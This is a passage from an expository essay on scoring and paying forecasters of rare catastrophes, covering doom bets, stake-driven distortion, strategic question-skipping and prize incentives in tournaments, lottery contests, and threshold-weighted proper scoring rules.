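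Another remedy is to pay the pessimist first. The economics website Econlib (2012) suggested this for bets with people who expect the world to end or the US government to default. The economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in such a bet (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

This bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems. It is in effect a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which he repays only if the world survives. If he values $100 in 2017 as much as $147 in 2030 (a rate of 3% a year), the bet is worth taking only if he thinks the chance of doom is above about 27%. But anyone who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate would do better to do that, whatever they believe about doom, because they wouldn't have to repay the bank if the world ended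 either. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes a later bet in which he paid Greg Colburn $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 in less than four years. By the same calculation, that bet is worth taking only if Colburn thinks the chance of doom is above about 44%.

A bet like this gives only a minimum, but advance payment can also be combined with a scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster who reports a probability p of catastrophe receives $1,000 × (2p − p²) now and repays $2,000 × p later if there has been no catastrophe. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected gain is $1,000 × (2pq − p²), which is highest when p equals q. Someone who believes the probability is 10% and reports it receives $190 now, owes $200 later if there has been no catastrophe, and expects to gain $10.

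This works only if the forecaster spends the money in time, values money equally now and later, and can be relied on to repay. The incentive is also tiny for rare events. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.1% chance can expect to gain only a tenth of a cent by reporting 0.1% instead of 0%.

### Forecasters with their own stake in the outcome

Many of the people who know most about AI would gain or lose a lot from the events they forecast. Suppose an AI company employee's wealth will triple if the company reaches some milestone. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, so a small forecasting prize would be worth a third as much to the employee after the milestone. If the employee believes the chance of reaching it is 30%, the best report is about 13%. If a weapons incident would cut the employee's wealth to a quarter, a prize would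 be worth four times as much after the incident, and an employee who believed its chance was 5% would do best to report 17%.

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; also published as a chapter by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) analyses such outside stakes. They cause no distortion if an extra dollar is worth the same to the forecaster at any level of wealth. Otherwise they can distort reports under both scoring rules and lottery-based methods. Very small payments restore honest reporting as the best choice for a forecaster with no outside stake. They don't help the employee in the examples above, whose distortion already assumes a small prize.

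In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2010) tested these effects on 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso. Each participant forecast 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities from 3% to 90%. The experimenters then picked one event at random, rolled the dice and paid participants according to a version of the Brier score. In the basic setup, the highest payment was about $9. Other groups had payments ten times as large, a flat fee regardless of accuracy, or a bonus if the event happened. The table shows what the researchers' fitted curves imply for the simplest events.

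| Payment scheme | Typical report when the truth is 5% | When the truth is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $9 for accuracy | 13% | 84% |
| Up to $88 for accuracy | 35% | 67% |
| Flat fee, no reward for accuracy | 7% | 88% |
| Up to $9, plus $4 if the event happens | 15% | 79% |
| Up to $9, plus $18 if the event happens | 18% | 74% |

In Armantier and Treich's experiment, bigger prizes made the forecasts much worse, as the theory of risk aversion suggests they can. The largest prize was slightly more than a graduate's typical monthly starting salary. Theory also predicts that the bonuses would lower reports for both likely and unlikely events. They did so for likely events, but Armantier and Treich saw no obvious difference for unlikely ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that stakes distort forecasts, but it doesn't show the predicted distortion for rare events.

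Two more groups could bet on the event as well as forecast it, much as an AI researcher can buy shares in a chip company. In theory, people who bet only part of their money should all give the same forecast, whatever they believe. That forecast is 50% if a winning bet doubles the stake and 25% if it quadruples it. Participants didn't go that far, but they tended to bet heavily on likely events while giving them lower probabilities than the basic group did, in effect using the forecast to insure the bet.

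Armantier and Treich discuss several remedies. A grader can first ask each person about dice, measure how they distort known probabilities, and use that to correct their other forecasts. This is cumbersome, and it is unclear how to extend it to people with outside stakes. Paying in lottery tickets works in theory if the outside stakes are also lottery tickets. An experimenter can arrange that in a laboratory, but nobody can turn the stakes in a catastrophe into lottery tickets. When a forecaster has two paid tasks, the grader can pay for only one of them, chosen at random, but the grader must control both tasks. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved in 1995 that a broad class of methods can't guarantee undistorted answers if the grader doesn't know the forecaster's stakes.

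The remaining option is to pay forecasters a flat fee, regardless of accuracy. In the experiment, the flat-fee group had the least biased forecasts but also the noisiest. On the ten simplest events, its members put neighbouring probabilities in the wrong order 1.7 times on average, compared with 1.1 times in the basic group. For questions about catastrophes, the reduction in bias is probably worth the extra noise. Averaging many people's forecasts removes much of the noise, but it can't remove a bias they all share, and they may share one here because everyone has a stake in whether the world ends.

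## What happens when forecasters can skip questions or compete for a prize?

Under a proper score with fixed weights, forecasters do best by being honest on every question they answer. But many contests let people choose their questions, or pay only those at the top of the ranking. Both practices give forecasters a reason not to state their true beliefs on every question.

### Skipping the hard questions

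*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that someone who wants a low average Brier score should avoid uncertain questions, even if they know the true probability exactly. An honest forecast of q has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is highest at 50%. If a forecaster's average so far is 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8), they should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, because its expected score is worse than their average. A report between 40% and 60% is certain to worsen the average, because it scores more than 0.16 whichever way the question resolves.

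Question weights raise the stakes. Suppose a forecaster has answered questions with a total weight of W and has a weighted average of A. Answering another question, with weight w and expected score s, changes the expected average to

A + (s − A) × w / (W + w).

The forecaster should answer only if s is below A, whatever the weight, but the wrong choice does more harm when the weight is larger. The table shows what happens to someone who has averaged 0.10 on 20 questions, each with a weight of 1, and honestly answers one more.

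| Weight of the new question | Expected average if it is the weapons question (belief 30%) | Expected average if it is about an unlikely catastrophe (belief 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 0.192 | 0.025 |

At a weight of 100, an honest answer to the weapons question would nearly double the forecaster's average score. Answering would worsen the best forecasters' averages the most. Someone with an average of 0.24 would expect to improve it by answering 30%, while someone with an average of 0.10 would do better to leave the question blank. The most important question could therefore be answered mainly by the weakest forecasters.

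### Getting people to answer

If an organizer makes every question compulsory, forecasters can't pick only the easy ones. But someone who knows nothing about pathogens will then guess or copy others, and a pathogen expert with little time may not enter.

Another remedy is to add up scores instead of averaging them. A plain sum of Brier scores doesn't work, because a blank would count as a perfect zero, so organizers usually add up how much each forecaster beat the others by. Sempere and Lawsen prove that people should then copy the crowd's average rather than leave a question blank. Suppose three others report 10%, 20% and 60%. Someone who copies their average of 30% beats their average Brier score by 0.047 whether or not the event happens. If the question has a weight of 10, copying gains 0.47, so copying can be most rewarding on the heaviest questions. It also makes the crowd's forecast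 slower to respond to news, since people who copy rarely update. Metaculus discourages copying by hiding the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions.

Scores that compare people with each other also discourage sharing information. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because sharing was against their interest. A forecaster could also open fake accounts and make bad forecasts from them to look better by comparison.

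The organizer can instead average over all the questions and give each blank a set score. If a blank scores 0.25, the same as a 50% forecast, an honest answer never has a worse expected score than a blank, whatever the question's weight. But this rewards people just for answering. On a question with a weight of 10 about a catastrophe that everyone puts at 0.1%, anyone who answers will almost certainly finish 2.5 points ahead of anyone who doesn't. If a blank scores 0.10, forecasters get a better expected score by skipping any question where their probability is between about 11% and 89%.

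Sempere and Lawsen suggest scoring a skipped question as if the forecaster had reported the crowd's median. Forecasters then gain nothing by copying the median, and only those who think they know better than the crowd have a reason to answer. This seems to be the best option for heavily weighted questions, although it doesn't reward whoever answers first.

### Why a prize for first place distorts forecasts

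In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, two forecasters compete on one question and the better Brier score wins. One thinks the event is 80% likely, and the other reports 90%. If the first reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science website Kaggle to predict US college basketball games. He modelled his competitors' entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

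One question with a very large weight can make a long contest much like a contest on that question alone. Suppose Ann and ten equally good rivals answer the weapons question, with a weight of 100, and 20 others with a weight of 1 each. They all believe the weapons question has a 30% chance of resolving yes, and their totals on the light questions never differ by more than 2 points. If everyone is honest, each has a 9% chance of winning. If Ann reports 25% instead, she gains 2.75 points on her rivals when the answer is no, so her chance of winning rises to 70%. Lying lowers her expected score by only 0.25 points.

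Her rivals can then report even lower probabilities, until most reports are near zero and somebody has a better chance of winning by reporting a high probability instead. In one stable outcome, eight forecasters report 0% and three report 100%, and nobody can improve their chances by changing their report. The average of 27% is close to what they all believe, but none of the individual forecasts is. Witkowski and colleagues mention a model in which a simple average of such gamed forecasts is even more accurate than an average of honest ones, but this does little to help an official who wants to hire one good forecaster.

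Short contests can reward distorted forecasts even when every question has equal weight. Sempere and Lawsen simulated contests with ten equally weighted questions. Some skilled forecasters moved their answer on the question nearest 50% to either 0% or 100%, and they did better than any other group. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly did worse than even the unskilled group, some of whom got lucky. In a separate simulation with forecasts of amounts, the gain from distorting one answer was much smaller after about ten questions.

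A clear favorite has the opposite incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a favorite can gain by hedging, however many questions there are. Suppose the favorite knows that each of 20 independent events has a 10% chance, while rivals report 50% on everything. The favorite wins with honest forecasts if fewer than six events happen, and with forecasts of 30% on everything if fewer than eight do. Hedging this way reduces the chance of failing to win outright from about 1.1% to 0.04%, but it makes the favorite's forecasts three times too high.

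Monroe and colleagues also prove that two well-matched rivals stay roughly honest if they are unsure enough about each other's forecasts and the outcomes. The researchers expect a larger group of good forecasters to exaggerate, because each has to beat the best of the others.

### The best forecaster may not win anyway

Even if everyone is honest, a large contest can be a poor way to find the best forecaster. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 people answering 100 questions. Their typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, and each person was equally likely to be too high or too low on each question. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won.

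The best forecasters give almost the same answers and so get almost the same score. The weaker ones vary more, and there are so many of them that a few are lucky enough to err in the right direction on most questions. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25 points over 100 questions, where lower is better. Someone who randomly reports 40% or 60% on each question scores 26 on average, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster.

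If one of the 100 questions has a weight of 100, that chance rises to about 50%. When the weaker forecaster's forecast on that question leans toward the outcome that occurs, they gain 9 points there and lose only about one point on all the others combined.

The paradox depends on some contestants being very accurate. When Aldous made everyone's errors 15 points larger, better forecasters were more likely to win, though still less reliably than one might expect. Real forecasters also see much the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, which the model does not include.

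### Sharing the prize by squared score

Metaculus instead shares its prize pool among many forecasters, in proportion to the square of their total weighted Peer scores. Anyone whose total is negative, meaning they did worse than the others overall, gets nothing. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring*, a post on the site, that paying in proportion to the total itself would spread the money too thinly. Applied to past tournaments, the squared rule gave the best forecaster an average of 21% of the pool and the top ten 73%. Peer scores also stop people from profiting from easy questions. If everyone gives a 99.9% chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, they all score zero.

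Metaculus calls this scheme "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. It needs that condition because squaring rewards gambling. Suppose a forecaster expects a total of C from the other questions, and this question adds its weight w times a Peer score s. The part of the expected squared total that depends on this question's report is

2wC × (expected value of s) + w² × (expected value of s²).

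If C is positive, the first term rewards honesty, because the Peer score is proper. The second term rewards large scores, whether positive or negative, and grows with the square of the weight.

For a forecaster who agrees with everyone else about a question, honesty is best only if C is more than 100 times w. If C is smaller, moving the forecast slightly in either direction raises the expected square. Sylvain's example of a good forecaster averages 20 points per question. For honesty to be best on a question with a weight of 1, that forecaster needs more than five other questions, each also with a weight of 1. If the question has a weight of 10, the forecaster needs more than 50 of these other questions, and if it has a weight of 100, more than 500. Someone who averages 2 points, the median Peer score on yes-or-no questions, needs ten times as many.

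Disagreement with the crowd adds another distortion. Suppose a forecaster already has 600 points and believes the chance of an event is 30%, while everyone else reports 10%. With a weight of 1, the best report is about 35%. With a weight of 10, it is 99.9%, the highest that Metaculus allows. If the event happens, the forecaster's total rises almost fivefold. If it doesn't, the total becomes hugely negative, but the prize can't fall below zero. (These figures treat the sum of everyone's squared totals as fixed, which overstates the incentive for someone likely to win much of the pool.)

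Even when there are many questions, each one's weight must therefore be small compared with the total that a forecaster expects from the rest.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty can't be strictly the best strategy in a contest that picks a single winner from the forecasts and outcomes without any randomness. A set of yes-or-no questions can resolve in only finitely many ways, but a forecaster can submit infinitely many different reports, so some of those reports must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster whose honest report is one of these has no reason to choose it over the others.

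Their solution is to hold a lottery for each event:

1. Score every report with a strictly proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as one minus the Brier score.
2. Start each of the n forecasters with a 1/n chance of winning.
3. Subtract the average of the other forecasters' scores from each forecaster's own score, divide the difference by n, and add the result to that forecaster's chance.
4. Draw a winner using these chances.

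Suppose Ann reports 60% on the weapons question, Ben 30% and Cara 10%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.84, 0.51 and 0.19, so their chances of winning are about 50%, 33% and 17%. The chances always add up to 100% because the differences between their scores cancel out.

Ann has the best chance of winning if she reports her true beliefs. Her report affects only her own score, so her chance of winning is a third of that score plus an amount she can't change. She therefore maximizes her chance by maximizing her expected score, which requires honesty because the rule is strictly proper. This holds even if she thinks Ben knows more than she does. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores wouldn't guarantee honesty, because the sum would act as a weight that depends on the outcome.

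With several events, the organizer can pick one at random and give the prize to the winner of that event's lottery. Forecasters then do best by reporting honestly, even if the outcomes are correlated. But with n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster competing against ten others would win at most 18% of the time.

Alternatively, the organizer can hold a lottery for every event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. A better chance in one lottery then raises the chance of winning overall, because any lottery might turn out to be decisive. This proof requires forecasters to believe that each question tells them nothing about the others. If the events are also independent, the best forecaster wins with a probability of at least π when the number of events is at least

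(2(n − 1)² / Δ²) × ln(2(n − 1) / (1 − π)),

where Δ is the best forecaster's lead over the second best in expected average score. With eleven forecasters and a lead of 0.05, a 95% guarantee takes about 480,000 questions. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, report that the number needed grows in proportion to n log n for these lotteries, but only log n for an ordinary contest with honest forecasters. They credit these results to *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021), which also proposed a compromise that needs only log n and keeps reports close to beliefs.

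### Lotteries with unequal weights

Witkowski and colleagues count every event equally. The extension to unequal weights that follows is the present author's own.

If the organizer picks a single event, they can make each event's chance of selection proportional to its weight. A forecaster's chance of winning the prize is then a weighted average of their chances in the separate lotteries. Each report still contributes a positive constant times a strictly proper score, so forecasters do strictly best by reporting honestly for any fixed positive weights, even when outcomes are correlated.

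If the organizer holds every lottery, the winner of each one can receive points equal to the question's weight, and the person with the most points gets the prize. With independent beliefs, misreporting still can't improve a forecaster's chance of winning, but it may no longer reduce it. If the weapons question has a weight of 100 and 20 others each have a weight of 1, whoever wins the weapons lottery wins the prize. Reports on the other questions make no difference, so forecasters have no incentive to answer them honestly. The organizer can fix this by using the single-event method one time in ten, at random.

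Holding many lotteries on the same question instead would be a mistake, because with enough of them the luck averages out and the contest becomes an ordinary one again. Suppose a contest has one question and 101 lotteries, and whoever wins the most lotteries gets the prize. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% and knows that their only rival will report 90% does best to report about 85%.

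The accuracy guarantee also applies to the points system, with the effective number of questions replacing the number of events and Δ measured on the weighted average score. If one question has half the weight, the effective number is at most four, which is too few for the guarantee to be useful.

For AI risk, the single-event method is safer because many outcomes are correlated. But it gives forecasters little reason to work hard. In a contest with eleven people and a $10,000 prize, improving a weighted average Brier score by 0.1 is worth only about $91. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no strictly honest contest can reliably favor whoever has the better expected log score, so the organizer must use a bounded score, which limits the penalty for assigning a real danger a near-zero probability.

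Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used either the event lotteries or the compromise, and they think one reason is that organizers don't want to pick winners at random. A lottery would also do little to improve the incentives of forecasters who care more about their published rank than about the money, so Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose comparing each person's forecast with the average forecast of the most accurate other forecasters, instead of with the outcome. They tested this on a contest with 1,683 people and 50 questions, and on data from a US government forecasting program. In both, the new score predicted people's accuracy on other questions better than the usual score did. They haven't proved that honesty is the best strategy under the new score, which could also be a bad way to grade warnings.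 A forecaster who alone sees a danger coming would score poorly on that question even if the event happened, because the others in the comparison had missed it.

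## Can an honest score punish missed dangers more than false alarms?

A score can punish missed dangers far more than false alarms if the grader changes how much mistakes count at each decision threshold, the probability above which someone should act. Forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Multiplying the score when the event happens, by contrast, rewards them for exaggerating the risk.

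### Starting from a decision

Suppose an AI company can delay a release to add safeguards. The delay costs $2 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if the model turned out to be dangerous. Releasing now costs, on average, $100 million times the probability of danger, so the company should delay if that probability is above 2%. In general, a safeguard that costs C and prevents a loss L is worth buying when the probability of danger is above C/L.

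Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, turn this decision into a score. They set the loss L to 1, call the threshold c, and charge each forecast for what its user spends beyond someone with perfect foresight:

- A false alarm costs c, the price of an unnecessary safeguard.
- A miss costs 1 − c, because the user suffers the whole loss but perfect foresight would still have paid c for the safeguard.
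- A correct decision costs nothing.

At a threshold of 2%, a miss costs 0.98 and a false alarm costs 0.02, so this score punishes misses 49 times as heavily.

The score is also proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is q, a report above c has an expected penalty of c(1 − q), and a report at or below c has an expected penalty of (1 − c)q. The penalty for reporting above c is smaller exactly when q is above c, so no other report has a lower expected penalty than an honest one. For example, when c is 2%, someone who believes 3% has an expected penalty of 0.0194 for reporting anything above 2% and 0.0294 for reporting anything else. But the score isn't strictly proper, because reports of 3% and 90% receive the same penalty.

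Forecasters have no reason to misreport their beliefs here because the penalties match the threshold. If the grader kept the same penalties but counted a forecast as a warning only above 50%, someone who believed the probability was 3% would do best to report more than 50%.

### Building a whole score out of thresholds

A forecast usually has many users with different thresholds, and a grader can add up the costs over all of them:

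score = ∫₀¹ w(c) × (cost at threshold c) dc.

Here w(c) is the weight on threshold c. The sum is proper because each of its terms is proper. If the weight is positive throughout the range, the sum is strictly proper, since any report that differs from the forecaster's belief falls on the wrong side of some thresholds.

Conversely, Schervish (1989) showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that essentially every proper score for yes-or-no questions is a sum of this kind, apart from terms the forecaster can't affect. The weight w(c) is how sharply the earlier bowl-shaped curve bends at c. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) describe the weights as a portfolio of future decisions for someone who doesn't yet know which one they will face.

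The Brier score has a weight of 2 at every threshold. If a forecaster reports p and the event happens, every threshold from p upwards produces a miss, and the total cost is

∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − p)².

If the event doesn't happen, every threshold below p produces a false alarm, and the total is

∫₀ᵖ 2c dc = p².

The log score has a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit near 0% and 100%. The same two sums then give −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. This is the usual log score with its sign reversed, so that lower is better.

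The Brier score therefore suits a user whose safeguards are as likely to cost 90% to 91% of the harm as 0% to 1% of it. That is a strange assumption for catastrophes, because most safeguards anyone would consider cost a tiny fraction of the harm. Under the Brier score, thresholds between 40% and 60% have about 22 times the total weight of thresholds between 0.1% and 1%. Under the log score, the lower range has nearly three times the weight of the higher one.

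### What this does to small probabilities

The regret from reporting p when the true probability is q is the sum of w(c) × |c − q| over the thresholds c between p and q. These are the only thresholds at which reporting p leads to the wrong decision.

If the event in a tail question has a 0.1% chance, a forecaster who reports 1% has a regret of about 0.00008 under the Brier score and 0.0067 under the log score. A forecaster who reports 60% for a fair coin flip has a regret of 0.01 under the Brier score and 0.020 under the log score. The coin-flip error is thus more than 120 times as bad as the tenfold error about the rare event under the Brier score, but three times as bad under the log score.

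Neither ratio is right for everyone. Suppose a user can spend $50 million on a safeguard against a $10 billion harm, so the safeguard is worth buying if the probability of harm is above 0.5%. If the true probability is 0.1% and the forecast is 1%, the user spends $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. If the true probability is 1% and the forecast is 0.1%, the user saves $50 million but accepts an expected loss of $100 million. Both errors matter a great deal to this user, but the coin-flip error would matter only if the safeguard cost between $5 billion and $6 billion.

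### Scores that concentrate on low thresholds

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, introduced a family of scores with weights proportional to

c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1).

Setting α and β to 0 gives the log score, and setting both to 1 gives the Brier score. If both are positive, the average threshold is α/(α + β), so making β larger than α shifts the weight towards low thresholds. Raising both while keeping their ratio fixed concentrates the weight around that average. Developers can also train AI systems on these scores. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that the score stays proper whichever α and β they choose, but the choice changes which mistakes count most.

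One of Buja and colleagues' examples has α = 1 and β = 3, for an average threshold of 25%. Scaled to the same total weight as the Brier score, the penalty for reporting p is 1.5(1 − p)⁴ if the event happens and 3p² − 4p³ + 1.5p⁴ if it doesn't. Reporting 0% therefore has a penalty of 1.5 if the event happens, while reporting 100% has a penalty of only 0.5 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 30% still minimizes their expected penalty by reporting 30%. For that person, reporting 10% has a regret of 0.084 and reporting 50% has a regret of 0.039, whereas both have a regret of 0.04 under the Brier score.

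The table compares this score with the Brier score, the log score and two other members of the family. The scores with α = 1 all have the same total weight.

| Score | Truth 0.1%, report 1% | Truth 1%, report 0.1% | Truth 50%, report 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (α = 1, β = 1) | 0.00008 | 0.00008 | 0.010 |
| Log (α = 0, β = 0) | 0.0067 | 0.0141 | 0.020 |
| α = 1, β = 3 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 | 0.0057 |
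| α = 1, β = 99 | 0.0041 | 0.0055 | almost 0 |
| α = 0, β = 1 | 0.0067 | 0.0140 | 0.0088 |

An average threshold of 25% is still far too high for tail questions, so the third score does little for them. With β = 99, the average threshold is 1%, and the regret for reporting 1% when the truth is 0.1% is about 50 times what it is under the Brier score. But this score puts almost no weight on thresholds above 5%. Someone who believes 10% and reports 90% has a regret of less than a millionth of a point, so the score, though strictly proper, gives forecasters almost no incentive to report such beliefs honestly.

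The last score in the table avoids this. Its penalty is −ln p − 1 + p if the event happens and p if it doesn't. The penalty for a false alarm is therefore at most one point, while the penalty for a miss has no limit. For small probabilities, this score is almost the same as the log score, but it gives the coin-flip error less than half the weight that the log score does.

### The choice changes who wins

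In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers tested how much this matters by comparing ten people who had answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events on a public forecasting website. The rankings under the Brier and log scores had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One person made some extreme forecasts that proved wrong, and came third under the Brier score but last under the log score.

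Merkle and Steyvers also compared 624 people with the crowd's average forecast on the questions each had answered. The average beat 519 of them under the Brier score, but only 333 under a beta-family score with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45. On every question, "yes" meant a change from the status quo, such as a new conflict. The average was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it gave low probabilities to some changes that did happen, and the beta-family score penalizes such misses heavily.

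Merkle and Steyvers looked for a score that would make the crowd's advantage disappear. They don't recommend this one, which barely distinguishes between reports of 70% and 100%. The result is still a reason for caution when scoring AI risk forecasts, because a crowd that wins on Brier scores may have won by predicting that nothing would happen.

They suggest choosing the average threshold first, then how tightly to concentrate the weight around it. The second choice made little difference to their results when the average was between 20% and 80%, but it mattered more when the average was extreme, as it would be for most catastrophes.

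Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecaster whose probabilities match the observed frequencies does well on calibration under every bounded proper score. But the comparison between two perfectly calibrated forecasters can still depend on which score is used. Foster and Hart construct a pair in which one forecaster does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under another proper score.

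A grader can avoid choosing weights by plotting each forecaster's loss at every threshold, which is called a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score. If the curves cross, the choice between them depends on how the user weighs missed dangers against false alarms.

Ann's and Ben's curves cross. The table shows each forecaster's total cost across the three opening questions, treating each question as a decision with the same potential loss.

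| User's threshold | Ann's cost | Ben's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 55% | 1.00 | 0.90 |

An official with a threshold of 40% should prefer Ann, because Ben's 30% on the weapons question would have led the official to miss the danger. An official with a threshold of 5% would have acted on either forecast, so Ann's higher number would have made no difference. When thresholds are low, telling 1% from 10% matters more than telling 30% from 60%.

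### When nobody knows the threshold

A forecast may have several users, and the grader may know only roughly at what probability each would act. In *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, Sharma (2026) looks for weights that protect whichever user is worst off.

Suppose a safety institute will act at some threshold between 0% and 10%, and an insurer will act at some threshold between 40% and 60%, with every value in each range equally likely. Sharma's method takes the higher of the two probability densities at each threshold. It then scales the result to a fixed total weight, without letting the weight at any threshold fall below a chosen minimum. With the same total weight as the Brier score and a minimum of 1, the weight is 6.5 between 0% and 10%, 3.25 between 40% and 60%, and 1 everywhere else.

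With these weights, either user's expected loss from bad decisions is at most 1.54 times the forecaster's regret. Under the Brier score, the multiple can reach 5. Averaging the two distributions and adding the minimum lowers the multiple to 1.67, so most of the improvement comes from giving any reasonable emphasis to the right ranges. If the institute would act at some threshold below 0.1%, the Brier multiple rises to 500, so a good Brier score guarantees very little about the institute's decision.

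Sharma's guarantee didn't lead to clearly better forecasts in experiments. In 20 runs on artificial data, models trained on the log score led to the best decisions for the worst-off user when the model had the right form. When it had the wrong form, the Brier score, the simple average and Sharma's weights were practically tied, and the log score was slightly worse. The experiments used only one simple type of model, so they are weak evidence about which score is best for grading people.

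Sharma also warns against simply multiplying each Brier score by the threshold weight at the stated probability, because the weight would then depend on the forecaster's report. The grader has to add up the losses over thresholds instead.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, study medical predictions, where a missed disease and a false alarm also do very different amounts of harm. They prefer to choose a lower and an upper limit and average over the range between them, because limits are easier to understand than α and β.

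A simple version for AI risk could use the log score's weights between 0.1% and 10% and no weight elsewhere. This is the same as raising every report below 0.1% to 0.1%, lowering every report above 10% to 10%, and then applying the log score. Compared with the best possible forecast, the penalty is at most 4.6 points for a miss and 0.10 for a false alarm, so a forecaster's record can recover from any single answer. The score is proper but not strictly proper, since all reports below 0.1% score the same, as do all reports above 10%. Adding a small multiple of the Brier score makes it strictly proper.

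### Low thresholds and combined forecasts

Officials often combine several forecasts into one, and averaging them can lead to the wrong decision when the threshold for acting is low. Suppose two experts start from a 1% base rate for some danger, and each finds evidence that raises their probability to 5%. If they both read the same report, the combined probability should stay at 5%. If their evidence is independent, the odds should be multiplied by about five for each expert, which gives a combined probability of about 22%. An official who averages the two forecasts gets 5% either way. With a threshold of 50%, the error doesn't change the decision, but with a threshold of 10%, the official wrongly does nothing when the evidence is independent.

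Tammet and colleagues tested such cases in simulations in which the right way to combine the forecasts was known. When two sources had independent evidence and started from 50%, averaging their forecasts led to the same decisions as the correct method at a threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 20%, averaging raised the average avoidable loss from 0.165 to 0.182. When the sources instead described alternative cases and averaging was correct, multiplying their odds led to worse decisions at thresholds of both 20% and 80%. A grader who only checks whether forecasts were on the right side of 50% would miss these differences.

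### Should the score contain values at all?

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a dispute about how to score forecasts of human extinction and similar disasters. Some scholars argue that underestimating such a risk is much worse than overestimating it, and that scores should reflect this. Others reply that abandoning proper scores would damage the field's scientific credibility.

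Karger and colleagues side with the second group. They want forecasters to give unbiased probabilities, and policymakers to apply their values afterwards, when they set priorities. If officials ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should teach them why small probabilities matter instead of inflating the forecasts. Karger and colleagues say proper scores help preserve a "firewall between accuracy and advocacy". They also predict that people who think disaster is imminent will be the most willing to exaggerate the risks and to deny doing so.

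A good reason to keep values out of the forecast itself is that people need the true probability to calculate expected losses. An official who trusts a forecast of 0.5% can multiply it by the billion lives at stake to get an expected loss of five million lives, but can't do this calculation if they suspect that someone raised the forecast from 0.5% to 2%.

Most proper scores don't treat underestimates and overestimates "symmetrically", although Karger and colleagues say they do. The α = 1, β = 3 score is strictly proper, yet for someone who believes 30%, it penalizes reporting 20 points too low about twice as much as reporting 20 points too high. Even the log score, which Karger and colleagues recommend over the Brier score for existential risk, penalizes underestimates more at low probabilities. If the true probability is 1%, reporting 0.1% has more than five times the regret of reporting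 1.9% under the log score, but the same regret under the Brier score, because both reports are off by 0.9 percentage points.

The log score is symmetric in a narrower sense. Swapping "yes" and "no" changes nothing, so it penalizes an underestimate at 1% as much as the matching overestimate at 99%. Under any proper score, neither an underestimate nor an overestimate can have a better expected score than the true probability. Karger and colleagues' argument depends only on this last property. A grader can therefore penalize missed dangers more heavily, which is much of what the first group wants, without giving forecasters a reason to exaggerate.

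Every proper score implies a value judgment about which thresholds matter. Karger and colleagues favor the log score partly because it fits the priorities of people trying to avoid existential mistakes, and that reason is a value judgment about errors.

Their concern about advocacy is still partly valid. Under a lopsided score, forecasters still expect to score best by reporting what they believe, but the lopsidedness affects which imperfect forecasters rank highest. If a tournament promotes its winners and publishes their average forecast, a score that penalizes overestimates less than underestimates may gradually select people who overestimate. A grader can check for this by testing the winners' calibration separately.

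Tying payment to the score can also lead a risk-averse forecaster to report too high a number. The forecaster from the earlier examples believed 5% and reported about 10% when paid by Brier score. At the same rate of pay per point, this forecaster would report about 13% under the α = 0, β = 1 score and 19% under the log score, because a higher report reduces the large penalty for a miss. Karger and colleagues also expect modified scores to confuse and exasperate forecasters. They don't test this, but people who hear that misses are penalized 49 times as heavily as false alarms could plausibly take it as a request for higher numbers. Organizers could pay a flat fee and tell forecasters that the honest number still has the best expected score.

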